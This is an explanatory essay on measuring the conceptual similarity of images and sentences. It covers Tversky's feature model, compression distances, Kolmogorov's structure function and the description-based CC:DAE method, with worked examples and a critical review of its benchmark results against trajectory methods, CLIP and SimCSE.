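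This makes similarity asymmetric. Suppose two countries share four features, the lesser-known one has one feature of its own, and the better-known one has five, all equally prominent. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the lesser-known country's similarity to the better-known one is 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3. In the other direction it is 4 − 2.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. In one test, 66 of 69 students preferred the statement "North Korea is similar to China" to "China is similar to North Korea". In another, two groups rated 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, and the average rating was higher when the less prominent country came first. Cosine similarity gives the same number in both directions, so it can't reproduce this effect. Tversky still considered symmetry a useful approximation in many situations.

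"Similar" and "different" aren't always opposites. When students were asked which pair of countries was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When other students were asked which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanys. People know more about the Germanys, so they can think of more features that the two share and more that distinguish them.

Similarity judgments also depend on the alternatives. When students were asked whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Much of this change could come from Norway and Sweden splitting the same votes, but Tversky found the same kind of effect when people ranked all the countries.

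Within a fixed task, though, features predict judgements well. One group of students listed the features of twelve vehicles, and another rated how similar the vehicles were. A measure based on the lists correlated with the ratings at 0.87. So Goodman's argument doesn't rule out a useful measure of similarity, but the measure has to include a choice of features and weights.

### Three obstacles for images

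Achille and colleagues describe three obstacles to measuring the similarity of images. First, random detail outweighs structure. Two photographs of the same scene differ in a huge number of tiny ways, which take far more bits to record than the scene itself. Second, as Goodman pointed out, no list of important properties is privileged. Third, a trivial difference can be enough to tell any two images apart. Two pictures of the same model of car are easy to distinguish if one car is red and the other blue, yet most people would call the pictures similar.

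They direct this last objection at contrastive models such as CLIP, which learn by telling examples apart, but it applies to CLIP only in part. CLIP is trained to match images to captions, so it gains little from encoding sensor noise that no caption mentions. It does gain from encoding any visible detail that helps pick out the right caption in a batch, even one that a person comparing two pictures would not care about.

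### What compression measures

One way to avoid choosing properties is to count all shared information at once, in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a file $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have a very short program. A million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. The choice of programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant. Similarly, $K(x|y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$. The normalized information distance is

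$$\frac{\max\{K(x|y), K(y|x)\}}{\max\{K(x), K(y)\}}$$

The distance is close to 0 if each file is easy to compute from the other, and close to 1 if they share almost nothing. *The similarity metric* proves that this distance is universal among a wide class of normalized distances, including all the computable ones. Roughly, if two files are close under any distance in the class, they are also close under this one. In Goodman's terms, it covers all the computable respects in which two files can be similar.

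No program can compute $K$ for every file, so in practice researchers replace it with the size $Z$ of the file after ordinary compression. Let $xy$ be the two files joined together, and call the file that compresses to the smaller size $x$. The normalized compression distance, which *Clustering by compression* defines, is then

$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{Z(xy) - Z(x)}{Z(y)}$$

*Image Similarity Using Sparse Representation and Compression Distance* (2012) mentions earlier uses of compression distances to group pieces of music by their notes and to detect plagiarism. Photographs contain much more random noise than notes or words do.

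Achille and colleagues show what noise does to this distance. Take a simple black-and-white image $s$ with $D$ pixels of one bit each. Make two copies, $x$ and $y$, and in each copy flip every pixel independently with a small probability $p$. The shortest way to describe a copy is to describe $s$ and then list the flipped pixels. The list takes about $H(p)$ bits per pixel, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

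Each copy therefore has a complexity of about $K(s) + D\,H(p)$. Describing both copies together requires $s$ only once but needs two lists, for a total of $K(s) + 2D\,H(p)$. Putting these into the formula for the distance, with $K$ in place of $Z$, gives

$$\text{NCD}(x,y) \approx \frac{D\,H(p)}{K(s) + D\,H(p)}$$

Suppose the image $s$ has a million pixels and takes 10,000 bits to describe, and each copy has 1% of its pixels flipped. Listing the flipped pixels in each copy then takes about 81,000 bits. The two copies agree on 98% of their pixels, but their distance is 0.89. If the same image had ten million pixels, the distance would be 0.99. The distance approaches its maximum as the resolution increases, because the lists of flipped pixels get longer while the description of $s$ stays about the same length.

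Achille and colleagues illustrate the problem with two pictures, made by adding different paper textures to the same clean ink print. Using the lossless compressor JPEG XL, they calculated a distance of 97.1% between the pictures, although most people would say that both show the same thing.

JPEG XL can't compress two images jointly, so the calculation uses $Z(x) + Z(y) - Z(s)$ in place of $Z(xy)$, which assumes that joint compression would save exactly the size of the clean print. The distance then simplifies to $1 - Z(s)/Z(y)$. The 97.1% distance therefore means the compressed file of the clean print is only 2.9% as large as that of the print on textured paper. The calculation shows that detecting the shared print would change the distance very little, but it doesn't test whether a compressor can detect it.

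The 97.1% figure is correct as a measure of shared information, because the textures are information too. Blurring both pictures first would make them score as more similar, but that requires deciding beforehand that fine texture doesn't matter, and someone comparing types of paper would care only about the texture.

### Separating structure from noise

In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate structure from noise without choosing the relevant properties by hand. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain it in *Algorithmic information theory* using two-part descriptions. The first part is a program for a set $S$ that contains the data $x$. The second gives the position of $x$ in a list of the members of $S$, which takes $\log_2|S|$ bits. Ideally, the first part captures the regularities in $x$ and leaves only the accidental details to the second. For example, to send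 a picture of rain over a slow connection, one can transmit only that it shows rain and let the receiver place the drops at random.

Kolmogorov's structure function gives the smallest possible second part when the first part can use at most $C$ bits:

$$h_x(C) = \min\{\log_2|S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le C\}$$

Suppose $x$ is a string of 1,000 bits with a 0 in every odd position and coin flips in the even positions. In the table, we assume that 20 bits are enough to specify the set of all strings of this length, and that the rule about odd positions takes another 30.

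| Budget $C$ | Best set | Bits for the position of $x$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | All strings of 1,000 bits | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| 50 | Those with 0 in every odd position | 500 | 550 |
| 150 | Those that also match the first 100 coin flips | 400 | 550 |
| 550 | Only $x$ | 0 | 550 |

The 30 bits for the rule save 500 bits in the second part. Each further bit can only record a coin flip, which saves exactly one bit in the second part, so the total stops falling. The shortest description that reaches the lowest total is called the minimal sufficient statistic. Here it is the rule about odd positions, which is also what a person would call the structure of the string.

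No program can compute the structure function exactly. A program can keep finding better upper bounds that eventually reach the true value, as *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) explains, but in general it can't determine when they have reached it.

Achille and colleagues use a version for images in which a description $h$ assigns a probability $p_h(x)$ to every image $x$. The reconstruction loss, $-\log p_h(x)$, replaces $\log_2|S|$. A good short description of the two sheets of paper would specify the print and the general character of the texture, and would fit both pictures equally well. A distance based only on this description would correctly be close to zero.

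### A description that fits everything

Achille and colleagues argue that Kolmogorov's method fails to let the data determine what counts as structure if the descriptions can be arbitrary programs. Let $\ell(h)$ be the code length of a description $h$, the number of bits needed to transmit it. The total length of describing $x$ with $h$ is $\ell(h) - \log p_h(x)$, and the structure of $x$ is the shortest description that minimizes this total.

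Now suppose that one of the available descriptions is a search program. Given any image, it tries all the other descriptions in order of length and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. It can stop once the remaining descriptions are longer than the best total so far. Its own reconstruction loss is then

$$-\log p_{\text{search}}(x) = \min_h \big[\ell(h) - \log p_h(x)\big]$$

(The paper's appendix omits the minus sign on the left.) Apart from the fixed length of the search program, this is the lowest total possible for any description, and the program achieves it for every image by moving everything specific to the image from the first part of the message to the second. The search program is then the "structure" of both a car and a cathedral, although it contains no information about either. Achille and colleagues conclude that there is no canonical definition of structure, and that with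 such a rich set of descriptions the conceptual distance between any two images is zero.

The argument leaves out the length of the search program, which matters when the structure is simple. If the program took 200 bits, the 50-bit rule about odd positions would still be the shorter description. But a picture may have structure that takes thousands of bits to describe, and then the search program would be the shorter description.

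The search also has to be possible, but some computer programs never halt, and no general procedure can identify them. Achille and colleagues say that their argument still holds for most data, including the kind that real measurements produce, and cite a proof in *Algorithmic Statistics* (Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, 2001). The proof shows that a single set, containing all strings with complexity at most $k$, is a minimal sufficient statistic for every string of complexity $k$. By this standard, the only structure in a string is its complexity, so the first $n$ digits of π have the same structure as many patternless strings of about $\log n$ bits.

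This result depends on allowing a set to be described by a program that lists its members one by one and gives only a rough count of them. If the program must give the exact number, describing the set takes about $k$ bits, as many as describing the string itself, and the set is no longer a good description. Different strings can then have different structure, but for some strings the minimal sufficient statistic is the set containing only that string, so everything in the string counts as structure. According to Achille and colleagues, nontrivial statistics reflect information about which programs halt, which is no closer to what a person sees in a picture.

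Every distance becomes zero only at the point where the search program is the best description of both images. A larger budget leaves room for details of one image, and with enough of them, its best description no longer fits any other image. But each extra bit saves just one bit, whether it describes the car or the grain of the paper, so the structure function no longer puts structure before noise, which was the reason for using it.

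### What a restriction adds

A useful measure therefore has to limit the descriptions. In a simple example from Gács and colleagues, the only sets available are those of all strings with a given length and a given number of 1s. The structure of a string is then its number of 1s, which is all one needs to know about a series of tosses of a biased coin. But the string 101010… gets the same description as a random string of the same length with equally many 0s and 1s, because no available set expresses alternation. The restriction makes the description meaningful but also determines which regularities it misses. Grünwald and Vitányi likewise conclude that any measure of information that we can compute efficiently is relative to a class of descriptions and so is not objective.

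The theorem gives no reason to prefer any particular restriction. Allowing only linear functions, or only sums of concept vectors, would exclude the search program. Achille and colleagues choose English sentences because people already use language to communicate abstract concepts. This is a sensible reason, but it comes from outside the mathematics, and only a comparison with human judgements can test it.

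Using English alone doesn't exclude the search program either, because "try every description and use the best one" is a short English sentence. That sentence does no harm as long as the model that scores images against sentences can't carry it out, so the measure depends on the limits of that model as much as on the choice of language.

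## How can the length of a description measure similarity?

"A car" describes a photograph of a Ferrari and a photograph of a Fiat equally well, but the slightly longer "a Ferrari" fits only the first. Achille and colleagues' method, CC:DAE, builds a distance from this observation. It finds the best descriptions of each image at a given code length, tries them on the other image, and measures how much worse they fit. Two images are similar if only long descriptions fit one better than the other.

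### The best description within a budget

The method needs two probability distributions. The first, $p_{\text{code}}(h)$, gives every description $h$ a probability, and the code length of $h$ is $-\log_2 p_{\text{code}}(h)$ bits. The second, $p(x|h)$, is the probability of the image $x$ given the description, and the reconstruction loss is $\ell(x|h) = -\log_2 p(x|h)$. A language model can supply the first and an image generator the second. With a complexity budget of $C$ bits, the best description is

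$$h^*_x(C) = \arg\min_h \ \ell(x|h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\log_2 p_{\text{code}}(h) \le C$$

This is Kolmogorov's structure function with sentences in place of programs. Suppose there are only three descriptions and two photographs, with the following invented numbers.

| Description | Code probability | Code length (bits) | Loss, Ferrari photo | Loss, Fiat photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a car | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
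| a Ferrari | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| a Fiat 500 | 1/4 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

With a budget of at least 1 bit but less than 2, "a car" is the only description available, so it is the best one for both photographs. Exchanging their descriptions changes nothing, and the distance is 0. At 2 bits, the best descriptions become "a Ferrari" and "a Fiat 500". Exchanging them raises the loss of each photograph from 1 to 7, so the distance is 6 and stays at 6 for any larger budget.

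Code length differs from word count. "A car" and "a Ferrari" both have two words, but the rarer phrase takes more bits to encode. Extra words may also add no information about the image. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) padded the captions of 5,000 photographs without adding content, and separately wrote longer captions that combined details from five people's descriptions. They used CLIP to rank all 5,000 photographs by how well they matched each caption. On average, the right photograph ranked 27th for the original captions, 34th for the padded ones and 12th for the detailed ones. People also preferred detailed captions to padded ones of the same length. CC:DAE handles padding correctly in principle, because it measures length and fit separately. Padding adds length without lowering the loss, so a shorter caption beats a padded one.

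### From one description to a distribution

Searching all possible sentences for the best one is impractical. Achille and colleagues therefore look for a distribution $q(h)$ over descriptions that has a low loss on average:

$$q^*_x(h|C) = \arg\min_q \ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim q}[\ell(x|h)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_{\text{code}}) \le C$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far $q$ departs from $p_{\text{code}}$:

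$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_{\text{code}}) = \sum_h q(h)\log_2\frac{q(h)}{p_{\text{code}}(h)}$$

If $q$ puts all its probability on one description, this quantity is the description's code length. For other distributions, Achille and colleagues interpret it as the expected number of bits needed to send a description drawn from $q$ to a receiver who knows $p_{\text{code}}$ but not $q$. Both sides share an infinite list of descriptions drawn at random from $p_{\text{code}}$, and the sender transmits the position of one entry, chosen so that the selected descriptions follow $q$.

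The KL divergence is a lower bound on the number of bits the sender must transmit. *Communication Complexity of Exact Sampling under Rényi Information* (Hill, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) cites a proof that $\mathrm{KL} + \log_2(\mathrm{KL}+2) + 3$ bits are always enough, and another that some distributions require an extra logarithmic term. For a divergence of 1 bit, the upper bound is about 5.6 bits. The extra bits per description become negligible if the sender transmits many descriptions at once, but for a single short description the budget is not literally a message length.

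The solution has a simple form:

$$q^*_x(h) \;\propto\; p(x|h)^\lambda \cdot p_{\text{code}}(h)$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all descriptions, $Z_\lambda$, gives probabilities that add up to 1. The number $\lambda \ge 0$ depends on the budget. To see why, replace the constraint with a price of $1/\lambda$ for each bit of complexity. The quantity to minimise is then

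$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(x|h)] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_{\text{code}}) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,q^*_x) - \log_2 Z_\lambda\Big)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $q$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $q = q^*_x$. At λ = 0, the solution is $p_{\text{code}}$ for every image. As λ grows, probability moves to the descriptions with the lowest loss.

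For the Ferrari photo at λ = 1, the code probabilities times $2^{-\text{loss}}$ are 1/32 for "a car", 1/8 for "a Ferrari" and 1/512 for "a Fiat 500". Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 16/81, 64/81 and 1/81. The average loss is 135/81, or 5/3, and the complexity is about 0.99 bits. A distribution can therefore be slightly less complex than the single description "a car" and fit the photo far better, because it gives "a Ferrari" most of the probability but not all of it.

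### Two directed differences

Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the best distributions for images $x_1$ and $x_2$ at the same budget. The first directed difference is how much worse the descriptions of $x_2$ fit $x_1$ than its own descriptions do:

$$\Delta_{2\to1}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{q_2}[\ell(x_1|h)] - \mathbb{E}_{q_1}[\ell(x_1|h)]$$

This can't be negative, because $q_1$ has the lowest loss on $x_1$ of all distributions within the budget, and $q_2$ is one of them. Achille and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which would make every distance zero or negative. The sign above is the one that agrees with their explanation and plots. Swapping the images gives $\Delta_{1\to2}$, and the conceptual distance is the average:

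$$d(C) = \tfrac12\big(\Delta_{2\to1}(C) + \Delta_{1\to2}(C)\big)$$

At λ = 1, the Fiat's descriptions have an average loss of 513/81, or 19/3, on the Ferrari photo. The directed difference is 19/3 − 5/3 = 14/3. The example is symmetrical, so the difference in the other direction and the conceptual distance are also 14/3. Repeating the calculation at other values of λ gives the rest of the curve.

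| λ | Complexity (bits) | Loss with own descriptions | Loss with the other's | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 2.57 | 5.43 | 2.87 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.67 | 6.33 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 1.09 | 6.91 | 5.82 |
| very large | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

An extra bit of complexity lowers the loss by $1/\lambda$ bits, which is more than one bit when λ is below 1 and less than one bit when λ is above 1. In the table, the sum of complexity and own loss is lowest at λ = 1, where it is 2.66 bits.

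The two directed differences need not be equal. Suppose the second photograph instead shows a car too far away for anyone to tell its make. Its loss is 2 for "a car" and 3 for each of the other descriptions, so with single descriptions and a budget of 2 bits, its best description is "a car". Using "a car" for the Ferrari photo raises the loss there from 1 to 4, a directed difference of 3. Using "a Ferrari" for the distant car raises the loss from 2 to 3, a directed difference of 1. Achille and colleagues suggest using these differences to judge to what extent one work contains another, which cosine similarity can't do because it is symmetric.

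### From a curve to a single number

The conceptual distance is a function of the budget, so Achille and colleagues get a single number by taking the area under the curve up to a maximum budget $C_{\max}$. A smaller area means greater similarity. They keep $C_{\max}$ small because they believe that people's sense of similarity depends on how quickly the distance starts to grow, and because any two images differ once the descriptions are detailed enough.

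The choice of maximum budget can change which pair of images counts as more similar. Suppose one pair has a distance of 0 up to 2 bits and 6 afterwards, and another has a distance of 0 up to 1 bit and 2 afterwards. With a maximum of 2 bits, the areas under the distance curves are 0 and 2, so the first pair is more similar. With a maximum of 3 bits, the areas are 6 and 4, so the second pair is more similar.

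The result also depends on whether one uses distributions or single descriptions. In the car example, the area up to 2 bits is 0 with single descriptions and about 8.7 with distributions. With distributions, the distance rises from the start and is already 1.5 at a complexity of 0.09 bits. Strictly, then, two images separate at a particular budget only when one uses single descriptions. With distributions, one has to choose how much distance counts as separation.

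### Computing the distance from captions

An image generator that can calculate $p(x|h)$ is often unavailable or slow. Achille and colleagues instead use a captioning model, which gives the probability $p(h|x)$ of a caption for an image. The calculation takes these steps:

1. Sample captions of both images. In the benchmark tests, Achille and colleagues sampled 20 descriptions of 20 tokens for each input. They used LLaVA for images and LLaMA-13B, a language model, for texts.
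2. Calculate the probability of every caption under both images, including the captions that came from the other image.
3. Convert these probabilities into reconstruction losses with Bayes' rule.
4. For a given λ, weight the captions to imitate a sample from $q_1$, and separately to imitate a sample from $q_2$.
5. Use the weights to estimate the average losses and the complexity of each distribution.
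6. Repeat for other values of λ, then interpolate to compare the two images at equal complexity.

The fourth step is importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution from samples of another. The captions come from the mixture $\pi(h) = \tfrac12 p(h|x_1) + \tfrac12 p(h|x_2)$. A caption that is twice as common in $\pi$ as in $q_1$ should count only half as much, so its weight for image $x$ is proportional to

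$$\frac{p_{\text{code}}(h)}{\pi(h)}\;2^{-\lambda\,\ell(x|h)}$$

and the weights then have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Achille and colleagues call the resulting estimate unbiased, but this is not strictly correct. The rescaling divides by a sum that is itself an estimate, which introduces a bias when the sample is finite. Estimates of this kind do approach the right answer as the sample grows, as Llorente and Martino (2025), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, discuss. With 40 captions, the sample also limits the budget. If $p_{\text{code}}$ equals $\pi$, as it did in the benchmark tests, the estimated complexity can't exceed $\log_2 40$, or about 5.3 bits, which it reaches when one caption has all the weight.

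The last step avoids finding the right λ for each budget. Complexity rises with λ, so one can instead calculate the loss and complexity for many values of λ and join the points. Achille and colleagues used 200 evenly spaced values from 0 to 100. That grid is coarse where the distance grows fastest. In the car example, its first four steps would cover almost 1.8 of the 2 bits.

### Why the image's own probability cancels

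Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x|h) = \frac{p(h|x)\,p(x)}{p(h)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ell(x|h) = -\log_2\frac{p(h|x)}{p(h)} - \log_2 p(x)$$

We can compute the distances without knowing $p(x)$, the probability of a particular photograph among all possible images, which is extremely hard to calculate. It adds the same number of bits to the loss for every description, so it doesn't affect which descriptions are best, and it cancels when the directed difference subtracts one loss on $x$ from another. For example, adding a million bits to all three losses of the Ferrari photo would leave every distance in the table unchanged.

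If the bits that record a photograph's grain are the same for every description, they also cancel, so noise doesn't dominate the result as it did with compression distances.

The other new quantity, $p(h)$, is the probability of the caption averaged over all images. It doesn't cancel in the same way, because it differs from one caption to another. One could estimate it from a large collection of images, but Achille and colleagues found that averaging over just the two images in question works well:

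$$p(h) \approx \tfrac12 p(h|x_1) + \tfrac12 p(h|x_2)$$

This shortcut weakens one of the arguments for the method. Unlike the contrastive models that Achille and colleagues criticise, CC:DAE is supposed to describe each image independently. But with the shortcut,

$$\frac{p(h|x_1)}{p(h)} \approx \frac{2}{1 + p(h|x_2)/p(h|x_1)}$$

which depends only on how much more probable the caption is for one image than for the other. The caption with the lowest loss on $x_1$ is therefore the one that best distinguishes it from $x_2$, even if it is an odd description of $x_1$.

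A small λ limits this problem, which is another reason to keep the budget small. The ratio above can't exceed 2, so at λ = 1 it can at most double a caption's weight relative to $p_{\text{code}}$, and captions that are improbable for both images remain unimportant. At λ = 10, it can multiply the weight by 1,024.

Even without the shortcut, a small budget doesn't exclude every trivial difference. For a red and a blue car of the same type, the best description may include colour even at a small budget, because "red" is a short word that conveys a lot of information about the pixels. Whether colour matters depends on how much it improves the fit per bit added to the description, which depends on the choice of models.

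### Reading the descriptions

CC:DAE outputs descriptions as well as a distance, so a person can check what the comparison is based on. Achille and colleagues illustrate this with real photographs of a Ferrari in an open space and a Fiat 500 in an alley. Short descriptions fit both cars about equally well. At a budget of 36, the best separate descriptions are "A Ferrari" and "Red Fiat 500 car", while the best common one is "Italian car brand". The descriptions show how the images differ and what they share, and the budget shows how much detail it takes to tell them apart.

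Finding the shared descriptions takes some care. The conceptual distance can also be written as

$$d(C) = \sum_{i=1}^{2} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{h\sim q_\cap}[\ell(x_i|h)] - \mathbb{E}_{h\sim q_i}[\ell(x_i|h)] \Big)$$

where $q_\cap = \tfrac12 q_1 + \tfrac12 q_2$. (Here too the printed version has the opposite sign.) Achille and colleagues propose that the most probable descriptions under $q_\cap$ explain why two images are similar. But $q_\cap$ is a mixture of the two distributions, so a description can be probable under it by fitting only one image very well. In the car example at λ = 1, it gives "a Ferrari" and "a Fiat 500" about 40% each and "a car" only 20%. A better rule is to look for descriptions that are reasonably probable under both $q_1$ and $q_2$. "A car" has a probability of 20% under each, while "a Ferrari" has 79% under one and 1% under the other.

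Producing the descriptions in the published plots also took more work than the benchmark procedure. According to Achille and colleagues, asking LLaVA for longer descriptions produced made-up, irrelevant details. They had it list 40 short facts about each image instead, and generated 40 more that fit both images. A search program then combined these facts into increasingly long descriptions. Calculating the loss with LLaVA at every step would have been too slow, so the search used CLIP's similarity between the image and the text. For each budget, the plots show the best description found, with code lengths from LLaMA. The final distances don't use CLIP's scores, but those scores affected which descriptions were available, even though the method is meant as an alternative to CLIP's measure of similarity.

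### Choosing style or content

Goodman objected that "similar" means little until someone says in what respect. In CC:DAE, the captioning prompt can specify the respect. Achille and colleagues compare a photograph of Notre-Dame, a pointillist painting of Notre-Dame, and a pointillist painting of a boat on the Seine. The two pictures of Notre-Dame are closer with the prompt "Describe the content of the image", and the two paintings are closer with "Describe the style of the image". The prompt changes $p(h|x)$, and so changes the captions and the losses, but not the rest of the calculation. For this illustration, the search also penalised descriptions that CLIP matched to the other prompt, so the separation of style from content was not due to the prompts alone.

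*But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?* (Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues, 2026) offers similar control without generating text. It uses a sparse autoencoder to turn each image's DINOv3 embedding into a list of concept activations, then takes the cosine similarity of the lists. Users can change the weight of any concept. Between long-sleeved and short-sleeved clothes, the average similarity was 0.49 with all the selected concepts, 0.59 without the sleeve concepts, and 0.09 with only the sleeve concepts. However, ignoring the neckline raised the similarity between V-neck and crew-neck clothes only from 0.63 to 0.64, probably because patterns and other features mattered more.

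Roberts and colleagues argue that generated text is a slow and indirect way to reach concepts that are already in the embedding. Their method takes less computation for large collections because it needs only one list per image, while CC:DAE has to score captions again for every new pair. But someone first has to work out what the units mean. Roberts and colleagues selected 59 of 100 concepts by hand, all of them for clothing. A prompt needs no such preparation and can name any aspect of the images that the captioning model can describe.

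### Trajectories as the case λ = 1

In the earlier paper *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023) represent the meaning of a text by the probabilities a language model assigns to all its possible continuations, which they call trajectories. Comparing two texts by the next word alone isn't enough, because a word like "The" is likely to follow almost any sentence. They therefore sample 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens from each text, calculate the probability of every continuation after each text, and average the absolute differences between the log-probabilities.

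This is almost CC:DAE with continuations in the role of descriptions and λ fixed at 1. If $p_{\text{code}}(h)$ equals the overall probability $p(h)$, Bayes' rule turns the best distribution at λ = 1 into

$$q_i(h) = p_{\text{code}}(h)\,\frac{p(h|x_i)}{p(h)} = p(h|x_i)$$

which is the language model's own distribution over continuations. The conceptual distance is then

$$d = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p(h|x_1)}\!\left[\log_2\frac{p(h|x_1)}{p(h|x_2)}\right] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p(h|x_2)}\!\left[\log_2\frac{p(h|x_2)}{p(h|x_1)}\right]$$

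Liu and colleagues' distance differs from the conceptual distance only in taking the absolute value of each logarithm. The two agree if every continuation sampled from one text is at least as probable after that text as after the other. In the car example, "a Fiat 500" has a small probability even for the Ferrari photo, so the results differ slightly: the conceptual distance is 4.67, and Liu and colleagues' is 4.81. The difference matters more for texts that are nearly the same. A continuation of one is then often slightly more probable after the other, so the positive and negative logarithms largely cancel in the conceptual distance, while their absolute values add up in Liu and colleagues' distance.

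The methods also differ in two smaller ways. Liu and colleagues divide each log-probability by the number of tokens, which changes the relative weight of continuations that end early. Setting λ to 1 for both texts also doesn't usually give their distributions the same complexity, whereas CC:DAE compares them at equal complexity. The published version of the CC:DAE paper therefore calls the trajectory method "a variant of a special case". CC:DAE adds the rest of the curve, from short descriptions that fit almost anything to detailed ones that fit a single input.

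The formula for λ = 1 is half the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. *Conjuring Semantic Similarity* (Liu and Soatto, 2024) uses the same divergence for the reverse task, comparing texts through images. In this method, Stable Diffusion removes noise from an image step by step, guided by one text. At each step, the method measures how differently the model would change the image if the other text guided it. It then swaps the texts, repeats the process, and adds up the differences. For "Snow Leopard" and "Bengal Tiger", the explanation is visible in the images, where spots turn into stripes and vice versa.

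## Do description-based measures agree with human judgement?

A conceptual distance is useful only if it ranks pairs roughly as people would. Achille and colleagues compared CC:DAE's distances with human ratings of how similar two sentences or two photographs are. They report Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings of the same pairs agree. The tables below show these correlations multiplied by 100, so identical rankings score 100 and unrelated ones score about 0.

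### Sentences

For sentences, the "descriptions" were 20 continuations of 20 tokens each, generated by LLaMA-13B, a 2023 language model. CC:DAE measured how well the continuations of one sentence fit the other. The table covers seven datasets of rated sentence pairs. "Trajectories" is the earlier method of Liu and colleagues, used with the same language model, and "plain likelihood" uses only the probability the model assigns to one sentence following the other.

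| | STS-B | SICK-R | STS12 | STS13 | STS14 | STS15 | STS16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC:DAE | 72.3 | 74.3 | 56.7 | 67.9 | 56.9 | 68.7 | 74.1 | 67.3 |
| Trajectories | 70.6 | 73.0 | 52.5 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 65.3 |
| Plain likelihood | 44.3 | 56.7 | 20.8 | 51.8 | 38.6 | 56.0 | 50.9 | 45.6 |
| CLIP | 65.5 | 68.6 | 67.7 | 68.5 | 58.0 | 67.1 | 73.6 | 67.0 |
| SimCSE | 76.9 | 72.2 | 68.4 | 82.4 | 74.4 | 80.9 | 78.6 | 76.3 |

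CC:DAE scores higher than the trajectory method on six collections and ties on the seventh, averaging two points higher. Using a larger language model, LLaMA-33B, raises the trajectory method's average to 66.6, an improvement about two-thirds as large. CC:DAE averages only 0.3 points higher than CLIP, and its results range from 6.8 points ahead on STS-B to 11 points behind on STS12.

The last row of the table above uses the scores from *SimCSE* (2021) because Achille and colleagues print them in the wrong columns. Their error makes CC:DAE appear to beat SimCSE on STS-B by 72.3 to 68.4, when SimCSE's score is 76.9. The error doesn't affect the average, and CC:DAE still has the higher score on SICK-R, a dataset designed to test how the meanings of words combine.

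Achille and colleagues also claim to beat every method not explicitly trained on human annotations, but SimCSE is a counterexample. The version that averages 76.3 was trained on a million unlabelled sentences from Wikipedia. It processes each sentence twice, with different units switched off at random, and learns to make the two embeddings similar to each other and different from those of other sentences. A second version, which learns from human labels of whether one sentence follows from another, averages 81.6. CC:DAE does show that a general language model can match CLIP at comparing sentences without being trained to compare them.

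Some of CC:DAE's two-point gain may also come from tuning two of its settings. Achille and colleagues found that a small maximum budget agreed better with human ratings than a large one, and that one choice of $p_{\text{code}}$, the distribution that determines code length, did better on the benchmarks than another. They don't say that they made these choices on separate data.

The choice of $p_{\text{code}}$ also changes what the benchmarks test. In the published illustrations, the code lengths come from a language model, so long or unusual sentences take more bits. In the benchmark runs, $p_{\text{code}}$ is the average of the two distributions that produced the descriptions, so "complexity" measures how selectively the method weights descriptions from this shared pool. The descriptions were also all sampled at the same length, so the benchmarks don't test whether people find two things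 more similar when it takes a longer text to tell them apart.

### Photographs

LLaVA generated the image descriptions. The human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, come from Crisscrossed Captions and cover pairs of MS-COCO photographs and photograph-caption pairs.

| | Two images | Image and caption |
|---|---|---|
| CC:DAE | 81.44 | 67.71 |
| Trajectories | 81.47 | 67.63 |
| CLIP | 72.08 | 64.60 |
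| Plain likelihood | – | 29.46 |

CC:DAE beats CLIP by nine points on pairs of images. Achille and colleagues take this as evidence for comparing images through descriptions instead of through features that distinguish them. But the comparison changes the model as well as the method. CC:DAE uses LLaVA, which combines a CLIP image encoder with a large language model trained to generate text about images, while the CLIP model in the table is fairly small (ViT-B/16).

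The trajectory method uses the same captioner as CC:DAE and does just as well, so the curve over complexity budgets does not improve accuracy on images. This is less surprising because the trajectory method is nearly the same as CC:DAE at λ = 1. The other points on the curve reweight the same captions and evidently leave the ranking of pairs almost unchanged. They may still help people see where two images diverge, but no benchmark here measures that.

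### Altered captions

Achille and colleagues also tried CC:DAE on SugarCrepe, which tests whether a model can tell an image's true caption from an altered one. They computed the distance from the image to each caption and chose the closer caption, sampling 10 descriptions of at most 10 tokens for each input. The last row shows the best score that any of four contrastive models achieved on each task.

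| | Swap objects | Swap attributes | Replace object | Replace attribute | Replace relation | Add object | Add attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC:DAE | 73.6 | 78.8 | 91.0 | 82.1 | 82.2 | 77.0 | 86.0 |
| Trajectories | 69.9 | 76.6 | 90.4 | 80.6 | 78.8 | 75.7 | 82.8 |
| Plain likelihood | 77.6 | 86.0 | 78.8 | 77.7 | 73.3 | 36.2 | 76.2 |
| Best contrastive | 65.0 | 74.9 | 96.9 | 88.1 | 74.8 | 93.1 | 86.1 |

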